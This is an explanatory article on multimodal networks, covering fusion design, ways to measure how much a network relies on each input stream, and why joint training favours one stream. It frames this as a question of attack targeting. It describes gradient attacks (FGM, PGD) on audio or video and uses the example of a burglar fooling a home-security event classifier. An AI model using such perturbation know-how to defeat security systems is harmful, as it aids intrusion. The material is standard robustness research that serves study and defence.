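# Learned reliance on one modality as an attack target in multimodal networks

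## Multimodal networks and the attacker's choice of input stream

A multimodal neural network takes in more than one kind of input, called modalities or streams, such as sound and video, text and images, or camera pictures and distance readings from a laser scanner (LiDAR). Engineers combine streams because one often carries information that another lacks. For example, a microphone can pick up breaking glass in the dark, and a camera can pick up an intruder who makes no noise. But training often leaves the network depending mainly on one stream.

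A multimodal network's reliance on one modality matters for security. Small, deliberate changes to an input can make a neural network give a wrong answer, and an attacker of a multimodal network has to decide which input stream to alter. Whether the obvious choice, the stream the network relies on most, is also the best one depends on several assumptions that are easy to confuse with one another.

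Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the lens of Adversary*, name home-security cameras as one use for an audio-video event classifier, a network that labels what is happening in a clip from its sound and picture. Suppose a camera's classifier has three labels: breaking glass, a scream and a barking dog.

### Encoders and fusion

*Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes audio-visual classifiers as typically having three parts, an audio encoder, a visual encoder and a fusion layer. Each encoder is a sub-network that turns raw input into features, a shorter list of numbers that keeps what is useful for the task. The fusion layer combines the two sets of features into one prediction. In the system that Li and colleagues built, the audio encoder receives a ten-second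 clip as a spectrogram, a grid of 400 time steps by 64 frequency bands that records the energy in each band at each step. The video encoder processes the frames in short windows.

Designers can fuse the streams at different depths. In early fusion the streams are combined at or near the input, and most of the network processes them together. In middle fusion each stream first passes through several layers of its own, and further layers then process the streams together. In late fusion each stream has a more or less complete network to itself, and the model combines the results only at the end. Nagrani, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Bottlenecks for Multimodal Fusion*, described late fusion as still a dominant approach to video classification. They proposed an alternative in which the streams exchange information at several layers through a small number of shared units.

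*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) gives an intuitive explanation of why the depth of fusion affects how far an attack can spread. When streams interact early, a tampered sound track can distort the features that the network extracts from a clean picture. Late interaction leaves the picture's features mostly unaffected, and the damage enters only where the streams meet.

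Names for these designs vary. *Multimodal Alignment and Fusion* (2024), a survey, uses the terms data-level, feature-level and output-level fusion. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) applies "early fusion" to a network that joins the outputs of two finished encoders, which is closer to what Li and colleagues call middle fusion. The useful distinction for an attacker is whether the streams interact before the final linear step, and late fusion here means that they do not.

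### Late fusion as a sum

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, and Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, both analyse the same simple late-fusion network. It joins the two lists of features end to end and passes the joined list to a linear classifier. Write xₐ for the audio and xᵥ for the video, and φₐ(xₐ) and φᵥ(xᵥ) for the features that the encoders compute from them. The classifier multiplies the joined list by a table of weights W and adds a list of constants b:

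h(x) = W[φₐ(xₐ); φᵥ(xᵥ)] + b

The result h(x) contains one score for each class. Every column of W multiplies exactly one feature, so the table splits into a block Wₐ that acts only on audio features and a block Wᵥ that acts only on video features:

h(x) = Wₐφₐ(xₐ) + Wᵥφᵥ(xᵥ) + b

Each class score is therefore an audio term plus a video term plus a constant, and the class with the highest score wins. Some invented numbers for a clip of a breaking window:

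| Class | Audio term | Video term | Constant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking glass | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Scream | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Barking dog | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The network classifies this clip correctly as breaking glass, with a margin of 2.7 over scream, the nearest rival class. The audio terms put breaking glass 3.0 ahead of scream, the video terms put it 0.5 behind, and the constants add 0.2. Breaking glass still wins easily without the video terms, but scream wins by 1.5 to 1.2 without the audio terms, so the correct answer on this clip depends on the sound. If the same holds across most clips, the network relies mainly on audio, and audio is its dominant stream.

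To cause a wrong answer, an attacker has to remove that lead of 2.7. Because the score is a plain sum, the attacker can do this equally well through the audio terms or the video terms. The difference is in how much the sound or the picture must change to shift its terms by that amount.

This separation holds only while the network processes the streams separately. In a transformer that mixes them at several layers, both inputs influence every internal unit, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such a network does not meet the assumptions of their analysis.

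### Perturbations, budgets and gradient attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ that an attacker adds to an input x to make the network's output wrong. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines it for audio by two conditions: the size of δ stays under a limit, and the output for x + δ differs from the output for x. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, which would be enough for a burglar who only needs the camera to miss the breaking window. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong answer, such as a false report of a scream.

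The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the limit on the size of a perturbation. A common measure of size is the l2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The spectrogram above has 400 × 64 = 25,600 entries, so changing every entry by 0.001 gives an l2 norm of 0.16, the same as changing a single entry by 0.16. Another common measure, the l∞ norm, is the size of the largest single change, which is 0.001 in the first case and 0.16 in the second.

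Zhang and colleagues give each stream its own budget, ‖δₐ‖ ≤ εₐ for audio and ‖δᵥ‖ ≤ εᵥ for video. A single-stream attack sets one of the two budgets to zero. The budgets are hard to compare because spectrogram entries and pixel values measure different things. With a budget of 0.5 in each stream, one change may be easy to notice and the other impossible. Any claim that one stream is easier to attack than another therefore depends partly on how the experimenters set the budgets.

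Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a weighted sum to explain why tiny input changes can matter. Suppose the sum has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m. If every input with a positive weight increases by ε and every input with a negative weight decreases by ε, the sum rises by εmn. With 25,600 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.1 and changes of 0.001, the sum rises by 2.56. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, although not linear overall, behave linearly enough for small changes to accumulate in the same way.

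To find the right nudges an attacker uses the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. The attacker leaves the weights alone and asks how the loss would respond to a change in each entry of the input. For an audio attack, call the resulting list of slopes gₐ. The fast gradient method (FGM) takes one step along it:

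δₐ = ε · gₐ / ‖gₐ‖₂

Dividing gₐ by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ε gives the perturbation the largest size allowed. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) presents FGM as the l2 counterpart of Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method, which moves every entry up or down by the same amount.

A single step works well if the loss keeps climbing in a straight line, which it may not do over the full distance ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made central to the study of robustness, takes many short steps and checks the direction each time. Against the audio stream alone it runs as follows:

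1. Start with no perturbation, or with a random one inside the budget.
2. Feed the perturbed audio and the clean video through the network, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the audio.
3. Add a step of length α in the direction of that gradient.
4. If the perturbation is now longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Li and colleagues write out this audio-only version and run it for ε/α iterations, so a budget ε of 0.3 and a step size α of 0.01 give 30 iterations. The scaling in step 3 applies to the l2 norm. *Prior Convictions* (2018) explains that under the l∞ norm, each update uses only the signs of the gradient.

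When only the audio is attacked, the clean video still affects the audio gradient, because the loss is computed from the fused scores. In a late-fusion network, this effect comes only through the final class probabilities, since the audio features do not depend on the video. With earlier fusion, the video also affects the gradient through the layers that process both streams together.

PGD searches for a harmful perturbation but isn't guaranteed to find the worst one, so a network that withstands it may still fail under a better attack. Yang and colleagues instead define a robustness radius for each input as the l2 size of the smallest perturbation that ties the correct class's score with a rival's. By definition, no smaller perturbation can change the prediction. A stream is highly vulnerable when a small change to that stream alone can make the fused prediction wrong.

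### What the attacker knows

FGM and PGD both need gradients, and computing exact gradients requires the network's weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (2025), calls an attacker with full knowledge of the system a white-box attacker. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, used mainly to test a system and any proposed defence against the worst case.

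Other attackers cannot see the weights but can submit inputs and see the outputs. Someone who buys the same model of camera could do this at home. If the device reports confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing a clip slightly and measuring how the scores change. If it reports only the winning label, the attack is harder. One approach starts from an input that the network already misclassifies and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers to look for a point closer to the original clip.

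The weakest attacker knows only the task, which is to classify household events from a camera's sound and video. This attacker can train a substitute network on similar data, run PGD against it, and use the resulting perturbation on the real camera. NIST describes versions of this approach that never query the target. They may work because, as Goodfellow and colleagues discuss, different networks trained for the same task often misclassify the same adversarial examples. NIST classes both attackers who can only query and attackers who know almost nothing as black-box, and uses gray-box for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights.

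The difference between being able to query the network and knowing only the task matters when choosing a stream. A white-box attacker can run PGD on the audio and on the video, then keep whichever works better. An attacker with queries can mute the sound, see whether the answers change, and then try perturbations in each stream. Only an attacker who knows nothing but the task must choose on general grounds, or trust that a substitute network is weak in the same stream as the target. A rule such as "attack the stream it relies on" would help this attacker most.

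### The argument from reliance to attack

The case for such a rule has four premises:

1. Training concentrates the network's reliance on one stream.
2. An outsider can tell which stream that is.
3. A small perturbation does the most harm in that stream.
4. The attacker can reach that stream.

In the camera example, sound separates screams from barking more readily than grainy video does, so the trained network relies on sound. A burglar who knows what the camera is for can guess this. A small change to the sound will therefore do more damage than an equally small change to the picture, and the burglar can make that change with a loudspeaker.

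Greedy learning is a plausible mechanism for the claim about training. Joint training tends to settle on the stream that is fastest to learn from and undertrain the others. In some cases, it also seems feasible for an outsider to guess which stream dominates. Peng and colleagues give wind as an example of an event dominated by sound, and football as one dominated by sight. The dominant stream is less obvious for a breaking window, and a real classifier has to cover many events.

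Yang and colleagues argue that a network's preference for one stream can make attacks on that stream highly effective. Their argument requires the preferred stream to be easy to perturb, but a network may rely heavily on a stream that is hard to perturb. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) lists over-reliance on a stream and unequal vulnerability between streams as separate weaknesses.

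Which streams an attacker can alter depends far more on the setting than on the network. Li and colleagues mention a second use for event classifiers, filtering the clips that people upload to social media. An uploader controls every audio sample and every pixel, and so can alter both streams. The burglar has to play sound through a loudspeaker, and it mixes with whatever else the microphone picks up. Since the burglar cannot know the recording in advance, a perturbation computed for one clip is of little use. A universal perturbation is more suitable, and Li and colleagues study one that they compute once over the whole training set and then add to every clip. However, they add it directly to the spectrogram, which is much easier than playing it across a room. Attackers can also alter visual input physically, and NIST cites printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and stickers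 on road signs. Some attackers can alter only one stream, however much or little the network relies on it. *SoundBreak* (2026) studies attackers who control only the audio input of models that combine sound, video and language.

The premises can fail in different ways. If training spreads reliance evenly, there is no dominant stream to attack. If outsiders cannot identify the dominant stream, the rule may be true but useless to the attacker who most needs it. It is worse for the attacker if reliance does not predict harm, because correctly guessing the dominant stream would then lead the attacker to the wrong target. If the attacker cannot reach the dominant stream, they have to use the other one, however little the network relies on it.

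Balancing methods aim to make a network learn from all its streams, and this may change which stream is the best target. One such method, the gradient modulation of Peng and colleagues, scales down the weight updates of whichever stream is ahead during training so that the other can improve. If the four premises hold, spreading reliance more evenly should remove the advantage of attacking the dominant stream. It might instead make the other stream the better target, or leave the best target unchanged. Peng and colleagues designed their method to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, and it does not include adversarial training, in which a network learns to resist deliberately perturbed inputs.

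## How to measure a network's reliance on each stream

Reliance is how much a trained network's correct predictions depend on having a given stream. The class scores were enough to show it for the single clip of a breaking window. Measuring it across a whole test set is harder because a trained network has no setting for "no audio", so researchers have to replace the missing sound with something and decide which accuracies to compare. On some networks, these choices change which stream appears dominant.

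### The conditional utilization rate

In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) proposed the conditional utilization rate for networks with two connected branches. Each branch processes one stream and makes its own prediction, and the network averages the two predictions. At several layers, a fusion module combines short summaries of the two branches' features and uses the result to scale the features in both branches up or down, so each branch's prediction depends on both streams.

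To find out how much one branch gets from the other, Wu and colleagues cut the connection. In every fusion module, they replace the other branch's summary with its average over the training set. The module still receives numbers in a normal range, but they are the same for every sample, so they carry no information about the sample being classified. For two streams A and B, the rate for A is:

u(A | B) = (accuracy of branch B when connected − accuracy of branch B when cut off) / accuracy of branch B when connected

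This is the share of branch B's accuracy that disappears when it stops receiving information from A.

Wu and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises hand gestures from ordinary colour video (RGB) and depth video, in which each pixel records a distance. The rate for depth given RGB was 0.63, meaning that the RGB branch lost 63% of its accuracy without information from depth. The rate for RGB given depth was 0.01, so the depth branch lost only 1% without information from RGB. They conclude that the network relied almost entirely on depth. The difference of 0.62 between the two rates was unusually large. The gap averaged about 0.4 across 60 networks that they trained on the same task with different learning rates and starting weights.

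Many networks do not have branches that predict separately. Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout (2025), in *MILES*, use a simpler form that needs only an extra classifier on each encoder, which they train alongside the main one. They compare the accuracy of the fused prediction with the accuracy of these single-stream classifiers:

u_A = (Acc_AB − Acc_B) / Acc_AB

u_B = (Acc_AB − Acc_A) / Acc_AB

Suppose a network is right 80% of the time with both streams, 75% with A alone and 30% with B alone. The rate for each stream is the fraction of accuracy lost when that stream is removed. It is (0.80 − 0.30) / 0.80 = 0.625 for A and (0.80 − 0.75) / 0.80 = 0.0625 for B, so the network depends much more on A.

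A rate can also be negative. On a dataset that pairs handwritten digits with recordings of spoken digits, Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout report 98.4% accuracy for an ordinary jointly trained network, 98.5% for its image classifier and 53.9% for its audio classifier. These accuracies give a rate of 0.45 for images and −0.001 for audio. The audio rate is negative because the joint network was slightly less accurate than its image classifier alone.

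The simpler form has two weaknesses. First, the formula for u_A does not include A's own accuracy. If B's classifier improved from 0.30 to 0.60 and the fused accuracy stayed at 0.80, u_A would fall from 0.625 to 0.25 even if nothing about A had changed. Second, an extra classifier shows what an encoder's features contain, which may differ from what the fusion layer uses. For example, a separate video classifier could do well on features that the fusion layer gives almost no weight.

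### Removing a stream or shuffling it

The missing-stream test requires no extra classifiers. The experimenter removes or blanks one stream, runs the unchanged network on the test set, and records the drop in accuracy. In driving research, for example, this means switching off the camera or the LiDAR. With the accuracies above, blanking A would lower accuracy by 50 percentage points and blanking B by 5.

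The test assumes that the network treats the replacement as an absence, which is not guaranteed. Muting the camera's microphone does not set the audio term in the late-fusion sum to zero. The audio encoder still computes features for the silent clip, and the classifier turns them into scores that may favour one of the three labels.

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, shuffle a stream instead of blanking it. Each test sample keeps its other streams but gets this one from another, randomly chosen sample. The perceptual score is the resulting loss of accuracy, averaged over several shuffles. In their tests, LXMERT, which answers questions about images, was right 69.0% of the time on a standard dataset. Its accuracy fell to 36.5% with shuffled images and 27.4% with shuffled questions, so it relied on both but more on the question.

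Gat and colleagues suggest two ways to scale the score. Dividing it by the network's own accuracy allows comparison of strong and weak networks on the same task. Dividing it by the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer makes different tasks easier to compare. The score can be negative if a stream causes more errors than it prevents.

With shuffling, every input is a real recording, so neither encoder receives anything strange, but the combination may be strange. A clip of a breaking window might arrive with the sound of a barking dog, which gives the network wrong evidence rather than no evidence. *SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) shows how much this matters by separating shuffles within a class from shuffles between classes. One network in the paper classified the sentiment of tweets from text and images with 95.0% accuracy. Replacing the text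 with that of another tweet with the same label did not reduce accuracy. Replacing it with text from a tweet with a different label removed 97% of the accuracy, leaving about 2.5%. Random guessing among the three labels would be right about a third of the time, so the network was following the wrong text rather than merely lacking information about sentiment.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Here the players are streams and the payout is usually accuracy. The calculation adds the streams one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each stream improves the result. Write v(A, B) for the accuracy with both streams, v(A) and v(B) for the accuracy with one, and v(∅) for the accuracy with neither. The value for A is then:

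φ_A = ½[v(A) − v(∅)] + ½[v(A, B) − v(B)]

*BalanceBenchmark* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses this to compare networks trained with 17 different balancing methods. It masks the absent streams to obtain the accuracies, and for two streams it measures imbalance as the absolute difference between their Shapley values.

If the network has the same accuracies as before and is right 10% of the time with no input, the value for A is ½(0.65) + ½(0.50) = 0.575, and the value for B is ½(0.20) + ½(0.05) = 0.125. They add up to 0.70, the network's total gain over having no input. Their difference is 0.45, the same as the difference between the two single-stream accuracies. These differences are always equal with two streams, because the other terms cancel. Dividing 0.45 by the fused accuracy of 0.80 gives 0.5625, which is the gap between the two rates in the MILES example. The imbalance figures of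 Xu and colleagues and of Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout are therefore closely related, although the two groups obtain single-stream accuracies in different ways.

Computing a Shapley value requires a definition of absence for every combination of streams, including the empty one. Hu and colleagues replace a single missing stream with zeros. When both streams are missing, they use the accuracy of always predicting the most common class, because an all-zero input produces one fixed answer that depends on arbitrary factors such as the network's starting weights. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) treats corrupted streams as absent. By that definition, six of the nine audio-video-text models in the benchmark had a negative Shapley value for audio, meaning that clean audio tended to make their answers worse than corrupted audio did.

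These values describe an already trained network. The appendix of *Lluna* (2026) points out that they do not predict what would happen if someone retrained the network without one of the streams. A retrained network might learn to get the same information elsewhere.

### Where the measures disagree

The measures mostly agree when a network uses only one stream, but other cases are more difficult. The table below shows four idealised networks on a task with two equally common classes. Each network is always right with both streams and right half the time with neither. We assume that blanking a stream removes its influence cleanly.

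| What the network uses | Accuracy with A alone | Accuracy with B alone | Loss without A | Loss without B | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A or B, either of which suffices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A and B, useful only together | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A for half the samples, B for the rest | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

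The simpler utilization rate would match the two loss columns, since the accuracy with both streams is 1.

**Redundant streams.** When either stream suffices, the missing-stream test shows no reliance on either one, even though the network needs at least one of them. Shapley values work better here because they also count what each stream contributes on its own.

Shuffling can give yet another result. Suppose that on every sample the audio terms put the correct class 3 points ahead and the video terms put it 2 points ahead. Either lead is enough on its own, so blanking one stream does not lower accuracy. But if the audio comes from a sample of the other class, it puts the wrong class 3 points ahead, which outweighs the video's 2-point lead for the correct class. This happens in half of all shuffles, so the perceptual score is 0.5 for audio. If the video comes from the other class, the audio's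 lead is still larger, so the perceptual score is 0 for video. The same network has no dominant stream by the missing-stream test, two equal streams by Shapley value, and a clearly dominant audio stream by perceptual score.

To test redundant streams, Wu and colleagues fed the same input to both branches of real networks. The gap between the branches' utilization rates averaged about zero over many training runs, but it was positive in some networks and negative in others. A deployed network may therefore rely more on one of two identical streams, even if reliance is equal on average.

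Gat and colleagues built a dataset in which the label depends on whether two hidden numbers, one in each stream, have the same sign. Neither number helps without the other. A small neural network learned the task perfectly, and shuffling either stream reduced its accuracy to chance, so each stream scored about 50 points. A linear classifier could not learn the combination, and its scores for both streams were close to zero. Reliance is a property of the trained network and can differ widely between networks trained on the same data.

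When a network benefits from combining two streams, adding up the losses from removing each one counts that benefit twice. Hu and colleagues tested an early-fusion network that reads two sentences, treated as separate streams, and decides whether one follows from the other. Shuffling one sentence reduced the network's accuracy by 43% and shuffling the other reduced it by 60%, a total of more than 100%. A two-stream Shapley value instead gives each stream half of the interaction between the two (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Which Modality Decides?*). The Shapley values for the same network were 21% and 38%.

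This makes the total correct, but it hides the difference between redundancy and dependence. The Shapley values in the second and third rows of the table are identical. Hu and colleagues therefore add a cooperation score:

C = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

The value is −0.5 when either stream suffices and +0.5 when the network needs both. This difference matters to an attacker because merely destroying the information in one stream would break a network that needs both, but might have no effect on one that can manage with either.

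Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025) object to measuring reliance by accuracy loss for the same reason in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*. They analyse the network's internal features to estimate how much information about the output is unique to one stream, shared by both or available only from the combination. These estimates clearly distinguish perfectly redundant streams from streams that are useful only together. But the final score for a stream is its unique information divided by the total unique information in all streams. In both of these cases no stream has any unique information, so the score is zero divided by zero.

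An average can also make a network look balanced when its individual predictions are not. *Enhancing Multimodal Cooperation via Sample-level Modality Valuation* (Wei, Feng and colleagues, 2023) compares two clips of motorcycling, one in which the motorcycle is hard to see and one in which its wheel is clearly visible. The network relies on different streams for the two clips. The paper also presents a dataset in which the contributions of sound and video are similar on average but vary from clip to clip.

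A network's reliance on a stream can vary widely with the type of question. Gat and colleagues tested CSS, a network that answers questions about images. Shuffling the images lowered its accuracy by 21 percentage points overall, but by only 0.6 points on yes/no questions and by 36 points on questions outside the yes/no and counting categories, so the overall figure describes neither group well. They also found that a crowd-counting network relied more on sound when the images were of low quality, so measured reliance also depends on the choice of test set.

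Wei and colleagues reveal this kind of variation by calculating a Shapley value for each stream on each sample. They score a correct prediction as the number of streams the network received, and a wrong one as zero. If audio alone is enough for a correct prediction and video alone is not, audio gets 1.5 and video gets 0.5. However, each stream gets 1 both when either stream alone is enough and when the network needs both, so per-sample values do not solve the earlier problem.

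The missing-stream test can overstate a network's reliance on a stream, because a network that has never seen a black frame or a silent clip may respond to one unpredictably. If silence happens to produce a high score for "barking dog", for example, muting the sound will cause errors even on clips that the network could have classified from the picture. The average that Wu and colleagues use is less extreme than zeros, but it can still be unlike any real sample.

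Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, measured how far replacements for missing data act as real inputs in networks that predict whether patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease within three years. Kamalov hid the results of up to four expensive tests, filled the gaps in five ways, and calculated how much of each prediction an explanation method attributed to the hidden tests. The share should have been zero, but it ranged from 12% to 23% across the five ways of filling the gaps, and from 28% to 45% when all four tests were missing. The exact amounts depend on the explanation method's reference point, but none of the five replacements was neutral.

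Shuffling avoids blanks but can also overstate reliance. Hu and colleagues tested networks that judge sentiment from speech and its transcript, on a dataset where 71% of the labels are positive. Judging by their figures, blanking the text probably left an early-fusion network with about 71% accuracy, no better than always answering "positive". Shuffling the text lowered its accuracy to about 63%, because the wrong transcripts made it answer "positive" less often. The perceptual score for text was 22% of the network's accuracy, while the Shapley value was 11%.

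### Losing a stream and changing it slightly

Blanking and shuffling replace a whole stream with a replacement that isn't chosen to maximize harm, whereas an attacker makes a small change and chooses the most harmful one available. The decomposition of Amit and colleagues does not alter the input at all.

Hasić and colleagues' method comes closer to an attack. It uses generative models to search for edits to an image and its text that change the network's answer, then restores one stream at a time to measure how much each matters. The search favours small, realistic edits, though it may replace a whole sentence. It does not look for the worst change within a fixed perturbation budget.

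In the camera example, removing the video terms would increase the margin for breaking glass from 2.7 to 3.2, because they slightly favoured scream. Any measure based on lost accuracy would therefore show no reliance on video for this clip. But an attacker is not limited to the video terms that a black frame or another real clip would produce. If a slight change to the pixels can raise scream's video term by 2.8, the network will classify the clip as a scream. Whether such a change exists depends on how sharply the video terms change with the pixels, which none of these measures captures.

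## Why joint training settles on one stream, and which one

Joint training adjusts all of a network's encoders to reduce a single loss. That loss depends on the network's answers, so a network that recognises breaking glass from sound alone can do as well as one that also uses the picture. Since training doesn't require the network to learn from both streams, it can come to rely heavily on one. This doesn't explain why such reliance is common or which stream the network will favour.

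Early work found that giving a network more kinds of input could make it less accurate. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) trained networks to recognise human actions in Kinetics, a collection of about 260,000 video clips in 400 classes. They used RGB video, sound, and optical flow, which estimates how each part of the picture moves between frames. A network trained on RGB alone was 72.6% accurate. Adding sound lowered accuracy to 71.4%, adding optical flow to 71.3%, and adding both to 70.0%.

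In principle, a joint network could match the RGB network by giving the other streams no weight, but training did not produce that solution. Wang and colleagues attribute this failure to overfitting, in which a network learns patterns that hold only for its training clips. The network with RGB and sound made fewer errors than the RGB network on the training clips but more on new ones. Sound overfitted the most and video the least, so a training schedule that suits one stream does not suit the other. Standard precautions against overfitting helped little, and the best brought the joint network only 0.3 points above RGB alone.

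A fall in accuracy doesn't show which stream a network relies on. The joint network might have neglected the sound, or learned misleading patterns from it. Wu and colleagues used their conditional utilization rate to test the hypothesis that a network comes to rely on the stream it learns from fastest.

### The greedy learner hypothesis

According to the greedy learner hypothesis of Wu and colleagues, joint training produces networks that rely on one stream, and that stream is the fastest to learn from. The network does not go on to learn properly from the others. The hypothesis rests on three assumptions:

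- Every stream carries some information about the correct answer.
- Some streams predict the answer better than others.
- Networks learn from different streams at different speeds.

Speed decides the outcome, so the hypothesis allows a network to settle on the less informative stream if it is quicker to learn.

Wu and colleagues trained their two-branch networks to minimise the sum of the branches' separate losses. In the hand-gesture network, training can therefore reduce the RGB branch's loss by improving either the branch's own weights or the fusion weights that bring in information from the depth video. If the depth information helps sooner, the loss falls before the RGB branch has learned much.

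Conditional learning speed compares the two routes. For any group of weights θ, Wu and colleagues measure the size of a training update as:

μ(θ) = ‖G‖² / ‖θ‖²

Here G is the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights. Dividing by the size of the weights matters because a given change has less effect on large weights than on small ones in the kind of network they use. For streams A and B, the speed of B given A is:

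s(B | A) = log (total μ of the fusion weights that bring B into branch A / total μ of branch A's own weights)

Both totals run over all the training steps so far. Suppose that in the RGB branch the updates add up to 4 for the fusion weights and 1 for the branch's own weights. The speed of depth given RGB is then log 4, or about 1.4. If the totals in the depth branch are 0.5 and 2, the speed of RGB given depth is log 0.25, or about −1.4. The difference of 2.8 means that the network has learned much faster from depth. This figure takes almost no extra computation during training because the training algorithm computes the gradients anyway, whereas the utilization rate requires accuracy measurements on held-out data.

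To see whether reliance was systematic, Wu and colleagues trained many networks on each of three tasks, varying the learning rate and the random starting weights:

| Task | Streams | Learning rates | Runs per rate | Networks | Size of average utilization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Single-colour image, grey image | 20 | 4 | 80 | about 0.3 |
| ModelNet40, 3D objects | Front view, rear view | 9 | 3 | 27 | about 0.1 |
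| NVGesture, hand gestures | RGB video, depth video | 20 | 3 | 60 | about 0.4 |

Many individual networks had a large gap between their two utilization rates. The gaps favored one stream on average when the streams differed, but not when they were duplicates, so the choice of stream was not purely random.

The dominant stream was not fully consistent across runs. Wu and colleagues report average gaps and histograms, but not the share of runs in which each stream dominated. The most revealing average is for ModelNet40, where the front and rear views are about equally useful. Networks trained on only one view reach 89% and 88% accuracy, respectively. Many networks trained on both still relied heavily on one view, so an average gap of only 0.1 suggests that the dominant view often changed from run to run.

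In the coloured-digit experiment, the stream that is faster to learn is less useful on new examples. Colour almost determines the digit in the training images but predicts it poorly in the validation images. A network trained only on the grey images reached 99% accuracy on new examples, and one trained only on the coloured images reached 41%. The joint network reached only 45%, even though it also received the grey images.

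This case is deliberately extreme, because the researchers changed the relationship between colour and digit after training. On the other two tasks, joint training did slightly better than the best single stream, by 0.8 percentage points on ModelNet40 and 2.2 on NVGesture when training from scratch. A network can therefore depend mainly on one stream and still gain something from the other.

The distribution of differences in learning speed closely resembled the distribution of utilization gaps, but this correlation does not establish that speed is the cause, because reliance on a stream could itself lead to larger updates on its route. An intervention gives stronger support. When Wu and colleagues accelerated the slower stream, the average gap fell from about 0.4 to 0.3 on NVGesture and from about 0.1 to zero on ModelNet40.

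Training settings also affect how heavily a network relies on one modality. Wu and colleagues trained more ModelNet40 networks with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero to keep the network simple, using ten penalty strengths and three runs at each. The utilization gap was markedly larger at the stronger penalties. Two developers with the same data could therefore produce networks that rely on one modality to very different degrees.

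### How a correct answer slows learning

The late-fusion network that adds audio terms and video terms shows more exactly how a fast stream can hold back a slow one. The network turns its class scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p of the correct class. Raising a wrong class's score by a small amount increases the loss in proportion to that class's probability. Raising the correct class's score reduces the loss in proportion to 1 − p. By the chain rule, the gradient for the audio encoder's weights θₐ is:

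∂L/∂θₐ = Σ_c (p_c − y_c) · Wₐ,c · ∂φₐ/∂θₐ

The sum runs over the classes c, y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and Wₐ,c is the row of audio weights for class c. The video gradient has the same form, with video weights and features. The remaining error, p_c − y_c, is the same in both gradients because the network computes the probabilities p_c from the fused scores. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (Vo, Fayek and Nguyen, 2026) identifies this shared factor as the root of the imbalance in late-fusion networks.

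With only two classes, the remaining error depends on the margin m alone:

error = 1 − p = 1 / (1 + exp(m))

Suppose the video terms put the correct class ahead by 0.5. A video-only network with this margin has an error of 0.378, so it still receives large updates. If audio terms add another 3 to the margin, the fused margin is 3.5 and the error falls to 0.029. The video encoder is no better, but its updates are about thirteen times smaller.

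The audio encoder's updates also shrink, though far less. Its margin of 3 would give an error of 0.047 in an audio-only network, so adding video reduces its updates by a factor of 1.6. If the video terms instead favoured the wrong class by 0.5, the fused margin would be 2.5 and the error 0.076, so the audio encoder would receive larger updates than it would alone.

The same remaining error scales learning in both encoders, so as it shrinks, useful learning ends early for both, when the slower encoder has further to go. The shared error does not by itself widen the gap in their relative speeds. In a simple model, each stream's margin starts at zero and grows at a constant rate times the remaining error. If the error stayed at 1, video would gain a margin of 1 per unit of time and audio would gain 6.

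The audio margin remains six times the video margin throughout training. After about 5 units of time, the audio margin is 3 and the video margin is 0.5, while a video-only network would have a margin of about 1.5. The video encoder keeps learning in the joint network, but it takes about 158 units to reach a margin of 1, roughly thirty times as long as it took to reach 0.5. Trained alone, it would reach a margin of 1 in 2.7 units.

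*The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes dominance as a structural consequence of joint training under a shared objective. The shared error is structural, since every late-fusion network trained on a single loss of this kind has it, but strong dominance also requires one stream to learn faster than the other. In the simple model, two streams with equal learning rates would share the margin equally and stop learning at about the same time.

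### Why a small lead can grow

An encoder with several layers can learn faster once it has begun to learn, because each layer's updates depend on the weights in the other layers. This can turn a modest advantage for one modality into almost complete reliance on it.

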